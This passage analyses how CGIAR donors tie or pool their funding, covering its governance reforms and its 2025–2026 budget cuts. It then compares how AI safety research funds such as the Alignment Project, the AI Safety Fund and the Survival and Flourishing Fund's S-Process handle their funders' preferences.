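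CGIAR described the $308 million budgeted for 2024 as higher than its 2014 peak. The budget was more than donors paid in during 2014 but less than the $353 million they paid in during 2013, and prices had risen a good deal since then.

### The return of program earmarks

While Window 2 was closed, donors assigned more than half of their Window 1 money to particular initiatives. In December 2024 the System Council brought Window 2 back, on the advice of a group of donors, center managers, board members and outside experts.

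Donors also got the right to give money to one part of a program, which the CGIAR calls an area of work. They had asked for this in 2017. Except for genebanks, the donor must match each dollar given this way with another dollar for Window 1 or for a program as a whole. It must also announce its choice by November of the year before, so the programs can plan.

The limit is weaker than it sounds, because a donor can obey it without untying any money. For example, a donor with $10 million could give $5 million to one area of work and the other $5 million to the program that contains that area.

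Still, bringing back Window 2 seems to have changed how contributions were labeled more than how much of the money was tied. Donors were expected to tie 57 percent of new pooled money in 2024, when Window 2 was closed, and 54 percent in 2025, when it was open again. Closing Window 2 had not lowered the tied share either, which was 57 percent in both 2020 and 2023. The new labels are at least more accurate, because money that a donor has assigned to one program no longer counts as a Window 1 contribution.

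One change did make tying more attractive. Under the fund's original design, a large Window 2 gift could reduce the Window 1 money going to the same program, so the gift could add less than the donor intended. Under the 2025 rules, an unplanned gift adds to the program's budget.

### The aid cuts of 2025

The CGIAR approved its 2025 budget just before its donors' plans changed. Sandra Milach, its chief scientist, reported in *Update on the Inception Phase for CGIAR’s 2025—30 science and innovation Portfolio* (2025) that by May it expected to lose $83 million from one funder alone, which she did not name. Of this, $55 million was for Window 3 and bilateral projects and $28 million for the pool. About a third of the CGIAR's money was pooled at the time, so the loss fell on pooled and other money roughly in proportion. The loss was a cut in aid and is almost no evidence about whether donors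 tied their money.

But tying made the cut harder to absorb. The research programs had expected $289 million of pooled money and were now likely to get $243 million. Only about $10 million of the drop was in donors' Window 2 gifts. The other $37 million was in Window 1 and money carried over from 2024, the only funds the CGIAR could move to where the gaps were worst. As a result, the share of the programs' pooled money that donors had tied rose from 55 percent in the budget to 61 percent. A third of the Window 2 money was tied to a single area of work.

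The 2026 budget is much smaller again, with $202 million in new pooled money, a third less than in the 2025 budget. In December 2024 the CGIAR had forecast $322 million for 2026 even if conditions turned out badly. Donors had pledged an additional $890 million at the UN climate conference in December 2023, and the 2025 budget had assumed they would pay some of it.

Some of the drop reflects more careful budgeting. The 2025 budget included $43 million that donors were discussing but had not pledged, while the 2026 budget includes only $11 million of such money. If the unnamed funder does not contribute, that would explain another $28 million. Together the two would account for about $60 million of the $99 million drop, or less if they overlap. The rest presumably comes from other donors giving less.

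In the 2026 budget, untied money falls from $133 million to $104 million. Its share of the pool still rises, from 44 to 52 percent, because tied money falls even faster, from $162 million to $94 million. If the untied share had stayed at 44 percent, untied money would have fallen by about $44 million instead of $29 million. Some donors may have moved money from Window 2 to Window 1, but the totals would look the same if donors who tie their money had left instead. The budget is also based partly on what donors said they were likely to do, and they can still change their minds.

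Money outside the pool seems to be falling less than pooled money. The CGIAR expects its 2 percent charge to raise $9.7 million from Window 3 and bilateral projects in 2026, which implies at least $485 million of such gifts. That would be 8 percent less than in 2023, while new pooled money is down by more than a third. Pooled money would then be at most 29 percent of what donors give, compared with 36 percent on the same basis in 2023. This is a rough estimate because some gifts are exempt from the charge, but including them would make the pooled share even lower. Donors may be leaving the pool for tied projects, or the donors who pool their money may have shrinking budgets. Following each donor from 2023 to 2026, as CGIAR did for 2012 to 2015, would help show which explanation is right.

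### Council seats as a reward

The CGIAR's working group on pooled money first met in April 2025. Renaud Seligmann, representing the World Bank, wanted the group to deal with free riding and the risk that donors would abandon Window 1. The group's final report, which Mendes wrote in November, recommended changing how donors earn seats on the council, how long they commit their money for, and what they pay toward shared costs.

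Donors already earned seats partly by how they gave. To decide who qualified, the CGIAR counted each Window 1 dollar three times, each Window 2 dollar twice and every other dollar once. A donor needed a weighted average of $10 million a year, which it could reach with $3.33 million through Window 1, $5 million through Window 2 or $10 million in bilateral projects.

These weights affect only some donors. Suppose a donor gives T million dollars a year, all of it in tied projects outside the pool, and moves x million to Window 1. It qualifies if

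3x + (T − x) ≥ 10, or x ≥ (10 − T) / 2.

A donor that gives $6 million has to move $2 million to get a seat, and may well do so, but one that gives $10 million or more qualifies without moving anything. In 2015 five donors gave an average of $104 million each, over half of the CGIAR's money, and the weights gave them no reason to untie any of it.

The working group proposed raising the threshold gradually until 2030, at least in line with inflation. This would extend the incentive to more donors, but it would also exclude some of those it is meant to reward. At a threshold of $20 million, a small country that put $5 million a year into Window 1 would lose its seat, while a large donor with $20 million of tied projects would keep one. Any threshold high enough to influence the largest donors would exclude almost all the others.

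Other parts of the proposal would weaken the incentive. The rules limited funders to 15 regular seats and 5 temporary ones. The group would instead give a seat to every funder that meets the threshold, so donors would never have to compete for seats by untying more money. A donor could also get a temporary seat by pledging money to Window 1 or 2 for at least three years. The proposal would also count pledges of Window 3 and bilateral money, at the lower weight. According to CGIAR's report on the group's early work, in May the group considered requiring every donor with a seat to put a minimum share of its money into Window 1. This would have affected the largest donors as well, but the final recommendations do not include it.

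Longer pledges are still worth having because they would make funding steadier, which was the 2010 fund's second aim. The Fund Council discussed pledges of three to five years but failed to act on that aim. But a donor could earn its seat by promising three years of bilateral projects at $10 million a year, which would give the centers steadier money that was just as tied as before.

### Charging more for tied money

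The working group warned that if the charge for shared costs stayed at 2 percent, covering the shortfall could use up Window 1. One option it considered in May was to charge 1 percent on Window 1, 2 percent on Window 2, and 3 or 4 percent on everything else. In November it left the rates to a review in 2026. It recommended that new rates apply to Windows 1 and 2 and to new Window 3 projects from 2027, and to bilateral projects from 2028.

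A flat 2 percent charge on the CGIAR's 2023 revenue would raise about $17 million if no gifts were exempt. The rates considered in May would have raised $21 million if tied projects outside the pool were charged 3 percent, or $26 million if they were charged 4 percent. Donors who tie their money would cover more of the shared costs, leaving less for other donors to pay.

The effect on donors' choices would probably be small. Moving a $10 million gift from a bilateral project to Window 1 would save $200,000 to $300,000. A ministry that wants its name on a particular project is unlikely to give that up to save 2 or 3 percent. In the earlier example of ten donors, a charge of 15 percent persuaded willing donors to untie.

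Donors may not pay the higher charge. When the CGIAR introduced the 2 percent charge, it told donors to treat it as a direct cost of research, but many bilateral donors counted it as overhead, which they already capped. Suppose a donor allows 12 percent for overhead on a $10 million project, or $1.2 million. The donor pays the same whatever the charge, but a 2 percent charge leaves the center $1 million for its own offices and managers, and a 4 percent charge leaves it $800,000. In 2017, CGIAR staff warned of the same problem with a 3 percent levy, which the Fund Council had considered in 2015 as a way to make tied crop research help pay for the genebanks. They said the money might come out of the centers' own income and threaten some centers' solvency. To discourage tying, a charge has to come on top of what the donor already pays, and the centers would have to turn down donors who refused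 to pay it.

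## Whether the central bodies could set priorities with pooled money

Donors put $323 million into the pool in 2023. The World Bank's evaluators had wanted independent scientists to set the research priorities. Since 2010 the CGIAR has instead tried giving that job to lead centers, central managers and five different boards, while a council of funders and regional representatives approved the budget.

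### Who decided under each arrangement

At first the CGIAR divided its pooled research into large programs, such as the rice partnership. Under the rules that CGIAR (2021) proposed to replace, the System Council endorsed a sum for each program's lifetime, and a lead center coordinated the work. The centers also had a say in the central board, since six members of the board set up in 2016 were center directors or sat on center boards.

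One CGIAR's designers wanted to end both arrangements. Under the plan in CGIAR (2020), three managing directors would run the whole network, the center heads would report to them, and the centers would combine their operations into a few large units. The directors would propose research projects to a common board and then to the System Council. Because the common board's members would also hold two thirds of the votes on each center's board, a center could hardly refuse the common board's decisions.

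| Years | Pooled research | Central board |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2016 | Programs, each with a lead center | Consortium Board, for a joint venture of the 15 centers |
| 2016–2020 | Programs, each with a lead center | System Management Board, with six members from the centers |
| 2020–2024 | From 2022, 32 initiatives without lead centers | System Board, whose members also sat on center boards |
| 2024–2026 | From 2025, 13 programs | Integrated Partnership Board, planned to have two members on each center board |
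| Since June 2026 | The same 13 programs | CGIAR Board, with 12 center chairs and six independent members |

### Why some centers stayed out

The System Council could not impose this plan, because each center is a separate legal body with its own rules. Host governments also had a say, because they give the centers tax exemptions, legal protections and in some cases land and laboratories, under agreements that recognize the centers as autonomous. Many people in the centers feared that a majority of outsiders on the board would break those agreements. Morrow Sodali's *CGIAR Unified Governance Review* (2023) reports that one center director said a minister could end the arrangement with a single signature. CGIAR's *Factsheet* on the transition promised that the CGIAR would honor the agreements in full.

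Twelve centers signed the integration agreement in February 2023. Some of Morrow Sodali's interviewees implied that worries about host countries were a critical reason others did not. Nuffoods Spectrum reported that ICRISAT's board resolved that April to join. CIFOR and ICRAF, which now work together as the Landscape Alliance, stayed out.

The CGIAR had also tried to write common governance into the definition of a center. The System Council and the central board approved the change, but it also needed approval from two thirds of the centers, and they were never asked to vote. The council had requested a revised definition after more consultation with Mexico, where CIMMYT has its headquarters, but according to the CGIAR, the consultation produced no agreement in 2022. The new research initiatives still started in January 2022, because the council could change the funding rules without the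 centers' consent. For 13 months, the CGIAR therefore ran a shared portfolio through centers that had not signed the integration agreement.

### A majority that central board members rarely used

The integration agreement required an independent review of the new governance in its first year. The parties hired Morrow Sodali, a consultancy, which surveyed 145 people, interviewed 64 and held a two-day workshop in Rabat. It concluded that the reform had not achieved its aims. In the survey, 57 percent said the arrangement was not fit for purpose, and a third said it was.

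The most convincing part of the review concerns workload, which left central board members little time for their job of setting priorities for the whole network. Seven central members each sat on 12 center boards that met twice a year, so each had 24 center meetings to attend. At their former length of two or three days, these meetings would have taken 48 to 72 days a year, but the members had contracts for 30 days and full-time jobs elsewhere. The center boards cut their meetings to two or three hours, and most gave up their own committees. Even so, some boards could not vote because too few central members came. One central member reported working 120 days a year, mostly on the centers' affairs.

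They also rarely used their majority. Center boards mostly decided by consensus, and each board member has a legal duty to put that center's interests first when acting for it.

The centers also had a financial reason to set their own priorities. Many interviewees asked why a center should follow One CGIAR's priorities if only 30 percent of its funding came from the pool. Large centers could raise their own money more easily than small ones, so the pool had the least influence over the centers that did the most research.

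The System Council and the central board, which both sat above the centers, had overlapping jobs. Survey respondents rated whether authority was divided efficiently and transparently between the two bodies, on a scale from −2 to 2. Council members gave an average score of 0.45 and board members −1.14. One senior manager said that making a decision involved more than 70 people.

The reform had some successes. Respondents praised the shared audit committee and tended to agree that the centers followed a common strategy. One center board member said the centers were no longer competing as they had.

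Morrow Sodali's review relied heavily on the opinions of insiders who had spent three years fighting over the reform. This weakens its account of who was to blame more than its findings on the workload and the unused votes. The review also didn't examine whether the research choices had improved, and it could not judge whether donors had too many seats on the System Council because its terms excluded the council's membership.

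After the Rabat workshop, the parties agreed to replace the central majority on each center board with two central board members and one audit committee member. CGIAR's *Update on the implementation of the Integrated Governance Arrangements* (2024) also describes a forum in which the heads of the centers would decide by consensus which services to share. They started with ethics, intellectual property, recruitment, internal audit, external audit and cybersecurity. Sharing these services could save money but doesn't involve choosing between research programs.

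### From 32 initiatives to 13 programs

Both donors and insiders thought the CGIAR was doing too many things. One System Council member complained to Morrow Sodali that it was "chasing 34 different directions". For 2025 the CGIAR regrouped its research into 13 programs, including a few that support the others. CGIAR (2024) says the new structure is in line with what evaluators of the previous portfolio recommended.

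The CGIAR replaced its 32 initiatives with fewer programs, but this did not necessarily reduce the amount of research. The initiatives' continuing science moved into the new programs, and the plan lists no work that the CGIAR decided to stop. More than 150 scientists from all the centers, along with others from the World Vegetable Center, wrote the program proposals. They knew the science, but each center's scientists had reason to keep their own work in the programs.

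An outside panel, the Independent Science for Development Council, reviewed the proposals. It is the closest thing the CGIAR has to the strong science council that the World Bank's evaluators wanted, but it can only advise. According to the CGIAR's summary, the council's study of global trends named eight areas that deserved more attention and none that deserved less.

The System Council approved the portfolio in December 2024, although key parts of the design were unfinished. After six more months of work on the portfolio, the panel concluded in August 2025 that it "should now be supported and implemented". Money was already short by then, but the endorsement did not specify which programs the CGIAR should protect.

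The table shows how the CGIAR divided two rounds of cuts. The budget figures, in millions of dollars, come from the CGIAR and cover Windows 1 and 2 together.

| Program | Original 2025 budget | Revised June 2025 | 2026 budget | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding | 51.8 | 36.0 | 21.6 | −31% | −40% |
| Animals and fish | 28.4 | 19.8 | 11.9 | −30% | −40% |
| Sustainable farming | 36.0 | 25.1 | 15.2 | −30% | −39% |
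| Diets and nutrition | 21.6 | 15.1 | 11.3 | −30% | −25% |
| Food frontiers and security | 12.6 | 8.9 | 6.9 | −29% | −22% |
| Scaling up innovations | 36.4 | 25.4 | 19.9 | −30% | −22% |
| Landscapes | 18.7 | 18.8 | 15.8 | +1% | −16% |
| Policy | 20.0 | 14.0 | 11.9 | −30% | −15% |
| Genebanks | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Capacity sharing | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | +16% | 0% |
| Gender equality | 12.0 | 8.5 | 8.9 | −29% | +5% |
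| Climate | 18.1 | 12.7 | 16.0 | −30% | +26% |
| Digital tools | 4.7 | 6.6 | 8.9 | +40% | +35% |

In the first round, nine of the 13 programs lost about 30 percent each. The CGIAR protected the genebanks and a few other programs but spread the loss evenly among the rest, as organizations often do when they have no ranking of programs or no time to use one. Donors are unlikely to have cut their Window 2 gifts that evenly, so the CGIAR probably used Window 1 to equalize the losses.

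The second round looks much more like a choice of priorities. Climate and digital work grew, while breeding, livestock and farming methods lost about two fifths of their budgets. The CGIAR also asked the centers to propose specific work for 2026. The proposals came to about $400 million, but the programs had $177 million to spend and had to turn down more than half.

This is the best evidence that central bodies have cut lower-priority work, but it has gaps. The centers may have asked for more than they expected to get. They can also continue rejected work if another donor pays for it, because they kept the right to raise and spend their own money. The budget lists no line of research that ended.

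### How the 2026 budget divides Window 1

The 2026 cuts followed a rule. CGIAR first counts the money that donors have tied to each program through Window 2. It then uses Window 1 in three steps:

1. It brings the genebanks up to a protected total of $26.5 million.
2. It gives the programs for capacity sharing, digital tools and gender equality the minimum they need to support the others, which comes to $20 million in all.
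3. It divides what is left so that each of the other nine programs has a total budget in line with its share of the benefits the CGIAR expects to produce by 2040. A safeguard limits how much a program's budget can change in one year.

The third step is a form of gap-filling, applied to programs instead of centers, so it partly cancels out donors' choices.

This works only until the council approves the budget. Suppose two programs have equal expected benefits, donors have tied $12 million to the first and $4 million to the second, and the CGIAR has $14 million in Window 1. It gives $3 million to the first program and $11 million to the second, so each has $15 million. Another donor then wants to give $6 million to the first program. If the donor announces the gift before the budget is set, the CGIAR moves Window 1 money to the second program and both end up with $18 million. If the donor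 waits until afterward, the first program ends up with $21 million and the second still has $15 million. Waiting doubles the first program's gain from $3 million to $6 million, at least until the next budget. The rule therefore rewards donors for giving late, and late gifts already made it hard for centers to plan.

Dividing money by expected benefits can also misdirect it, because a program's total benefits do not show what its next dollar would achieve. If one program could produce nearly all its benefits with half its budget, the other half might do more good in a smaller program, but the rule would not move it. Forecasts for 2040 are hard to check, too, and each program's staff have a reason to be optimistic.

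The forecasts strongly affect how much pooled money each program gets. The breeding program's share fell from 18 percent in the original 2025 budget to 12 percent in 2026. The three programs that lost the most all lost about 40 percent, which suggests that the safeguard kept the forecasts from cutting them further. Many supporters of pooling had expected it to protect breeding, which has the best-documented returns of anything the CGIAR does. Other work may now offer more, as the forecasts imply, or breeding may already have enough tied money.

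The rule also applies to little of the CGIAR's money. The programs have $84.5 million of Window 1 money in 2026. If no donor tied money to the genebanks or the three support programs, the sums protected for them would take $46.5 million of that and leave $38 million for the third step. The actual amount left for that step is between $38 million and $84.5 million, or 6 to 12 percent of the roughly $690 million that donors are expected to give the CGIAR through all routes.

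### What the central bodies cost

The central office, governing bodies and advisers have a 2026 budget of $44.1 million, or 20 percent of the $221.1 million pooled budget. The largest item is $16.6 million for business functions such as finance, communications, legal work and donor relations. Another $9.3 million is for scientific advice, impact studies and evaluation, $4.4 million is for the chief scientist's office, and $3.3 million is for the council, the board and their committees. Smaller amounts pay for the chief executive's office, regional liaison offices, and risk, ethics and audit staff.

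The remaining $5.1 million is for special projects with tied funding. Most of it comes from a Google grant for using AI in agricultural research. The centers and their partners help carry out this work, so it is hardly an administrative cost. Without these projects, the central bodies cost $39 million, or 18 percent of the pooled budget.

The central office costs about 6 percent of the CGIAR's income from all routes, with or without the special projects. This is the fairer figure for judging Fowler and Coffey's complaint that the CGIAR is top-heavy, because the central office also serves donors who give outside the pool. The figure excludes the centers' own overhead.

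Of the $104.1 million in untied Window 1 money, $19.6 million goes to central costs. About 19 cents of each untied dollar therefore goes to those costs, on top of the 2 percent charge. Donors who tie their money pay only the charge, which gives them another reason to tie it.

The CGIAR has been cutting these costs. Excluding special projects, the central budget fell by 25 percent between 2025 and 2026. Its share of the pooled budget still rose because the money for research fell faster.

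Some of the savings may make it harder to set priorities. The CGIAR is starting to divide money by forecasts of impact, but its advisory and evaluation service cut its planned spending by 28 percent and will produce less scientific advice and fewer evaluations and studies of cause and effect.

### The board of June 2026

The board that took office on 15 June 2026 has 12 center chairs and six independent members, according to CGIAR. Under the charter in CGIAR (2026), the board reviews the plan for spending untied money, and the CGIAR Council approves it.

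The board tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs three quarters of all the votes, or 15 of 19. Each chair has one vote for each center whose board they lead, and one chair leads the joint board of two centers. The chairs have 13 votes in total, and the independent members have six. The chairs therefore need at least two independent members to pass anything, and any five votes can block a decision.

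One can read this as a retreat from central control. In 2020 donors wanted central board members to hold a majority on every center's board. The centers' chairs now hold a majority on the central board. The council was to appoint the board created in 2024, but it has given up that role, and the present board appoints its own independent members. A center that faces a cut needs only a few allies to block it. If it loses, it can raise money elsewhere or leave the CGIAR with a year's notice.

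The new board could also be an arrangement that the centers will respect. The centers' general assembly, the outgoing board and the System Council all approved it, the council unanimously. The charter obliges centers to comply with the board's decisions and lets the board withhold pooled money, within the terms of its funding agreements, from those that don't. In CGIAR's *Chair's Summary* (2026), Renaud Seligmann, who now chairs the council, wrote that the center chairs should act in the shared interests of the partnership. They may find it easier to make their centers follow decisions that they helped to make. The people who held the majority planned in 2020 seldom dared to use it, although it seemed to offer more formal control than the new board has.

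The second reading is more plausible for decisions that place little burden on any center, such as common audit rules. The first is more convincing for decisions to shrink a center, because the charter does not remove each chair's legal duty to their own center. The CGIAR plans to review its research programs in the first half of 2028 and reallocate any money left unspent at the end of 2027. That will give the board a chance to move money away from centers whose chairs have votes.

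The Landscape Alliance had not taken its seat when the council met in June 2026. Its scientists had helped write the current research programs, but it had never signed the integration agreement. The council called on it to take part fully. CGIAR (2026) still counted 12 center chairs when it announced that Hailemariam Dessalegn, a former prime minister of Ethiopia, would chair the board from August.

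The empty seat could affect other centers' budgets. The alliance's chair would have two votes, one each for CIFOR and ICRAF, bringing the total to 21 and the number needed for a decision to 16. The charter leaves vacancies out of the count, but if the board instead treats the chair as an absent member, a decision will need 16 of the other 19 votes, and four votes will be enough to block it.

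## How existing shared funds for AI safety research treat their funders' preferences

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by testing them for dangerous abilities or training them to do what people intend. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder in the field. This grantmaker mainly spends money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. AI companies, governments and other donors also fund the research.

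Some of these funders already pool their money, or at least their judgment about how to spend it. The table shows how much say each arrangement gives them. "Not stated" and "unclear" mean only that the terms are not public, so such a fund may be tied or untied.

| Fund | Size | Who pays | Who chooses the grants | What a funder may specify | Help in kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million in its first round | British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, technology companies, foundations, investors | The UK AI Security Institute runs it, and outside experts guide its focus | Not stated | Cloud computing, credits for using AI models, expert advice |
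| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million since 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors | The Meridian Institute ran it until 2025, the Frontier Model Forum since | Not stated, though in 2024 the fund called itself independent of its funders | None mentioned |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3 million recommended in 2025 | Jaan Tallinn, with other funders in some earlier rounds | Evaluators, each with a weight set by the funder, who can change the result | Topics and recipients | None mentioned |
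| Long-Term Future Fund | Unclear | Individual donors, including Tallinn | The fund's managers | The choice of fund; otherwise unclear | Unclear |
| Coefficient Giving's multi-donor funds | Unclear for AI | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | Coefficient Giving's staff | The choice of fund; otherwise unclear | Unclear |

### Sixteen backers and some computing credits

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. In February 2026 OpenAI added £5.6 million and Microsoft joined, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's money and other new contributions brought the total to over £27 million.

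The first round of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funded more than 60 projects, at an average of roughly £450,000 each. It may be the only round for some time, since the institute says on the project's website that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026.

The institute names 16 backers but does not say how much each one gave, or whether a backer can pick a topic, reserve money for researchers in its own country or veto a recipient. Seven expert advisers guide the research focus. One of them, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. His advisory role was not a reward for OpenAI's gift, because he was already an adviser when Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported the launch, months before OpenAI gave any money.

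OpenAI's stated reason for giving is also hard to reconcile with steering the research. Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research, told Computer Weekly that the field needs independent teams that test different assumptions. But she was speaking to the press, and a funding agreement could still let OpenAI steer the research.

Some backers give computing instead of cash. At the launch, the UK government offered grantees up to £5 million in credits from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and invited new partners to contribute grants, computing or venture capital. Credits limit what a grantee can buy even if Amazon has no opinion about the research. They free up cash only if grantees would have bought the computing anyway. If the projects would have spent £3 million with AWS, then £5 million in credits would free up £3 million in cash for salaries and other costs, and the other £2 million in credits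 could buy only extra computing.

The credits are no use to a mathematician who works on paper, so they favor large experiments unless the fund's managers shift cash toward theory to compensate. This matters because two of the fund's advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, particularly want research that can prove an AI system is safe.

### A fund that AI companies set up together

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023. Its money came from the four founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, and from four philanthropic donors: Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, ran it.

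The AI Safety Fund has said more than the Alignment Project about its funders' influence. Its November 2024 call for proposals on AI and biosecurity, *RFP* (2024), stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that criticizing them would not disqualify a proposal. Applicants also had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy.

These rules protect researchers whose opinions a funder dislikes, but they don't specify who chose the topics, which were narrow. The call suggested, for example, testing whether a chatbot could help someone hide the steps of making a biological weapon or find out where laboratories store dangerous viruses. It welcomed other biosecurity ideas, but limited each project to one year and $600,000. A researcher would find these conditions about as restrictive as those of a bilateral project at a CGIAR center, although they came from one fund rather than from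 eight donors separately.

In December 2025 the AI Safety Fund chose 11 grantees from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The projects covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. AI companies need tests in these areas for their own models. An earlier project that the fund supported produced 322 questions about troubleshooting virus experiments, which companies' safety teams can now use.

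The fund's grants match the companies' needs, but that is not good evidence that the companies set the agenda. The public has as much reason as the companies to worry about AI and biological weapons, so an independent committee could easily have chosen the same topics.

The fund's independence became harder to judge in June 2025, when Meridian announced that it was closing and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The Forum is the companies' own association, and it now runs a fund meant to support independent tests of their models. Its current description of the fund, *AI Safety Fund*, does not explain who makes the final choice of grants or whether the 2024 promise still applies. The Forum says the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks.

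The Forum has been more explicit about one study that it funds jointly with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. The study compares novices doing laboratory work with an AI model's help to novices with only the internet. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, an independent board of biosafety and security experts reviews the results first, and its review determines whether and when they are published. This takes the decision to publish away from the two funders but does not by itself limit their say over the topic.

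### Donors who choose a fund and leave the grants to its managers

Donors to EA Funds, a charitable grantmaker, choose among several funds, and each fund's managers pick the grants. Of these, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has traditionally paid for AI safety. Giving to it is a mild form of tying, because the donor picks only the cause. The fund publishes reports on its grants and, unusually, anonymized examples of applications it narrowly rejected, according to *A qualitative case for LTFF*, an essay from inside the fund. This lets donors check the managers' judgment without picking the grants themselves. It is unclear whether a very large donor could negotiate narrower terms.

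EA Funds has since started a second fund in the same area, with a seed grant of about $1 million. It accepts donors of all sizes, as *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* explains, and mostly supports new projects. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. A ministry or large foundation would struggle to make many grants that small on its own, so the pool gives it a way to fund small projects as well as the managers' judgment.

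Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, changed its name to signal a move toward funds that several donors can join, according to the Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving*. It had already opened joint funds for reducing lead exposure and promoting economic growth. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it tries to be "a little bit more opinionated" than other advisers about where money does the most good. A donor who joins one of its funds therefore chooses a subject and accepts a good deal of advice on how to spend the money.

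It is unclear how much outside money goes into Coefficient Giving's AI grants, or on what terms. In one request for proposals on AI governance, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, it listed six subject areas and told applicants that Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, might fund strong proposals.

As long as one flexible donor supplies most of the money, a smaller donor's restrictions may have little effect, as with gap-filling at the CGIAR. If another donor gave $5 million for AI governance, Coefficient Giving could move $5 million of Good Ventures' money from governance to technical research. It could also leave its own budget unchanged, and the restriction would then work as the donor intended.

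### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes grant recommendations, and the funders or organizations acting for them pay the grants (Survival and Flourishing Fund 2026). Its recommendations grew from $2 million in late 2019 to $34.3 million in 2025, all of it on behalf of one funder, Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype. About $29 million of the 2025 total went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

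SFF calls its method the S-Process, for "simulation process". It works like this:

1. SFF and the funder invite a group of evaluators, known as recommenders. In 2025 there were 12.
2. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. The curve can fall or stay level, but it can't rise.
3. The recommenders compare their views, argue about the biggest disagreements and revise their curves.
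4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much value the funder sees in letting each of them direct another dollar.
5. Software hands out the money in small steps. At each step it picks the recommender whose next dollar the funder values most, and then the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most. After each gift, everyone moves further along their curve for that applicant.
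6. The funder can adjust the result.

The recommenders never have to agree on an agenda. Suppose a funder has $600,000 for two applicants, a lab that studies the inner workings of AI models and an institute that works on AI policy. The table shows how much value the two recommenders, Ana and Ben, see in each additional $100,000.

| Next $100,000 | Ana on the lab | Ana on the institute | Ben on the lab | Ben on the institute |
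|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Second | 8 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Third | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If the funder trusts Ana and Ben equally, they take turns. Ana gives $300,000 to the lab and Ben gives $300,000 to the institute. A committee that paid only for work both members valued would give the lab nothing, since Ben thinks it is useless.

Now suppose the funder trusts Ana more. It values each successive $100,000 that Ana directs at 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4, and each that Ben directs at 9, 5 and 1. The six highest values are 12, 10, 9, 8, 6 and 5. Four of them are Ana's, so she directs $400,000 and Ben directs $200,000. As a result, the lab gets $400,000 and the institute gets $200,000. The funder has moved $100,000 from policy to technical research without naming either applicant.

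The method can also reward free riding. In a version of the equal-trust example, Ana really values the institute's first $100,000 at 11, slightly more than the lab's. If she says so and has the first turn, she pays for it, and Ben then gives his whole $300,000 to the institute. The institute gets $400,000 and the lab $200,000, which is worth 32 to Ana. If she instead claims to value the institute's first $100,000 at only 3, Ben pays for it and she puts all her money into the lab. Each applicant then gets $300,000, which is worth 38 to her.

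Recommenders have less reason to do this than donors, because they are spending somebody else's money and have to defend their curves to one another. But the example shows that SFF's formula doesn't remove the problem in the earlier four-donor example, since it depends on recommenders reporting their views honestly.

SFF also accepts that many recommenders will dislike some of the grants. Its method is meant to favor applicants with at least one enthusiastic recommender, rather than applicants that every recommender is enthusiastic about (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). In 2025, SFF partly offset this by adding a simulated recommender that used the average of the real recommenders' curves.

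The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows the effect in its results for two research nonprofits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was due $1.6 million, 97 percent of it from a group of three recommenders and none from the simulated average. FAR.AI was due $919,000, including $676,000 from the average. Only about a tenth of the round's money came from the average, so having a few strong supporters still helped an applicant.

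### What the funder still decides

The S-Process gives funders influence without making them read every application. Three funders used it in a 2021 round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). In the second half of 2023, the two funders were Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology.

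In the 2023 round, two funders took advice from the same six people but allocated their money very differently. The Future of Life Institute's $1.5 million went to four organizations, three of which work on policy. SFF recommended that Tallinn's money go to more than 30. The Future Society, a policy group, was due $365,000 from the institute and $11,000 from Tallinn. The two funders may have weighted the recommenders differently or changed the results at the end, and SFF's announcement does not separate the two effects. Either way, each funder could follow its own preferences without having to persuade the other.

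Funders can also ignore the result. Before the 2023 round ended, Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The recommenders' formula came to $223,000 for the same group. SFF says that funders may make grants the process did not endorse.

A funder can also set money aside for particular topics, but this has been less binding than it looks. For 2025, SFF planned for each of two groups of three recommenders, one concerned with freedom and the other with fairness, to direct $2 million to $4 million. The freedom group directed $14 million and the fairness group $1.8 million. Every recommender could consider every eligible application, and much of the freedom group's money went to applicants who had not asked for that group's attention.

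The plan for 2026 separates money for different causes more strictly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million of Tallinn's money, including $2 million to $4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each of these three themes has its own recommenders, who see only the applications for that theme, so money for animal welfare can't go to AI policy during the round.

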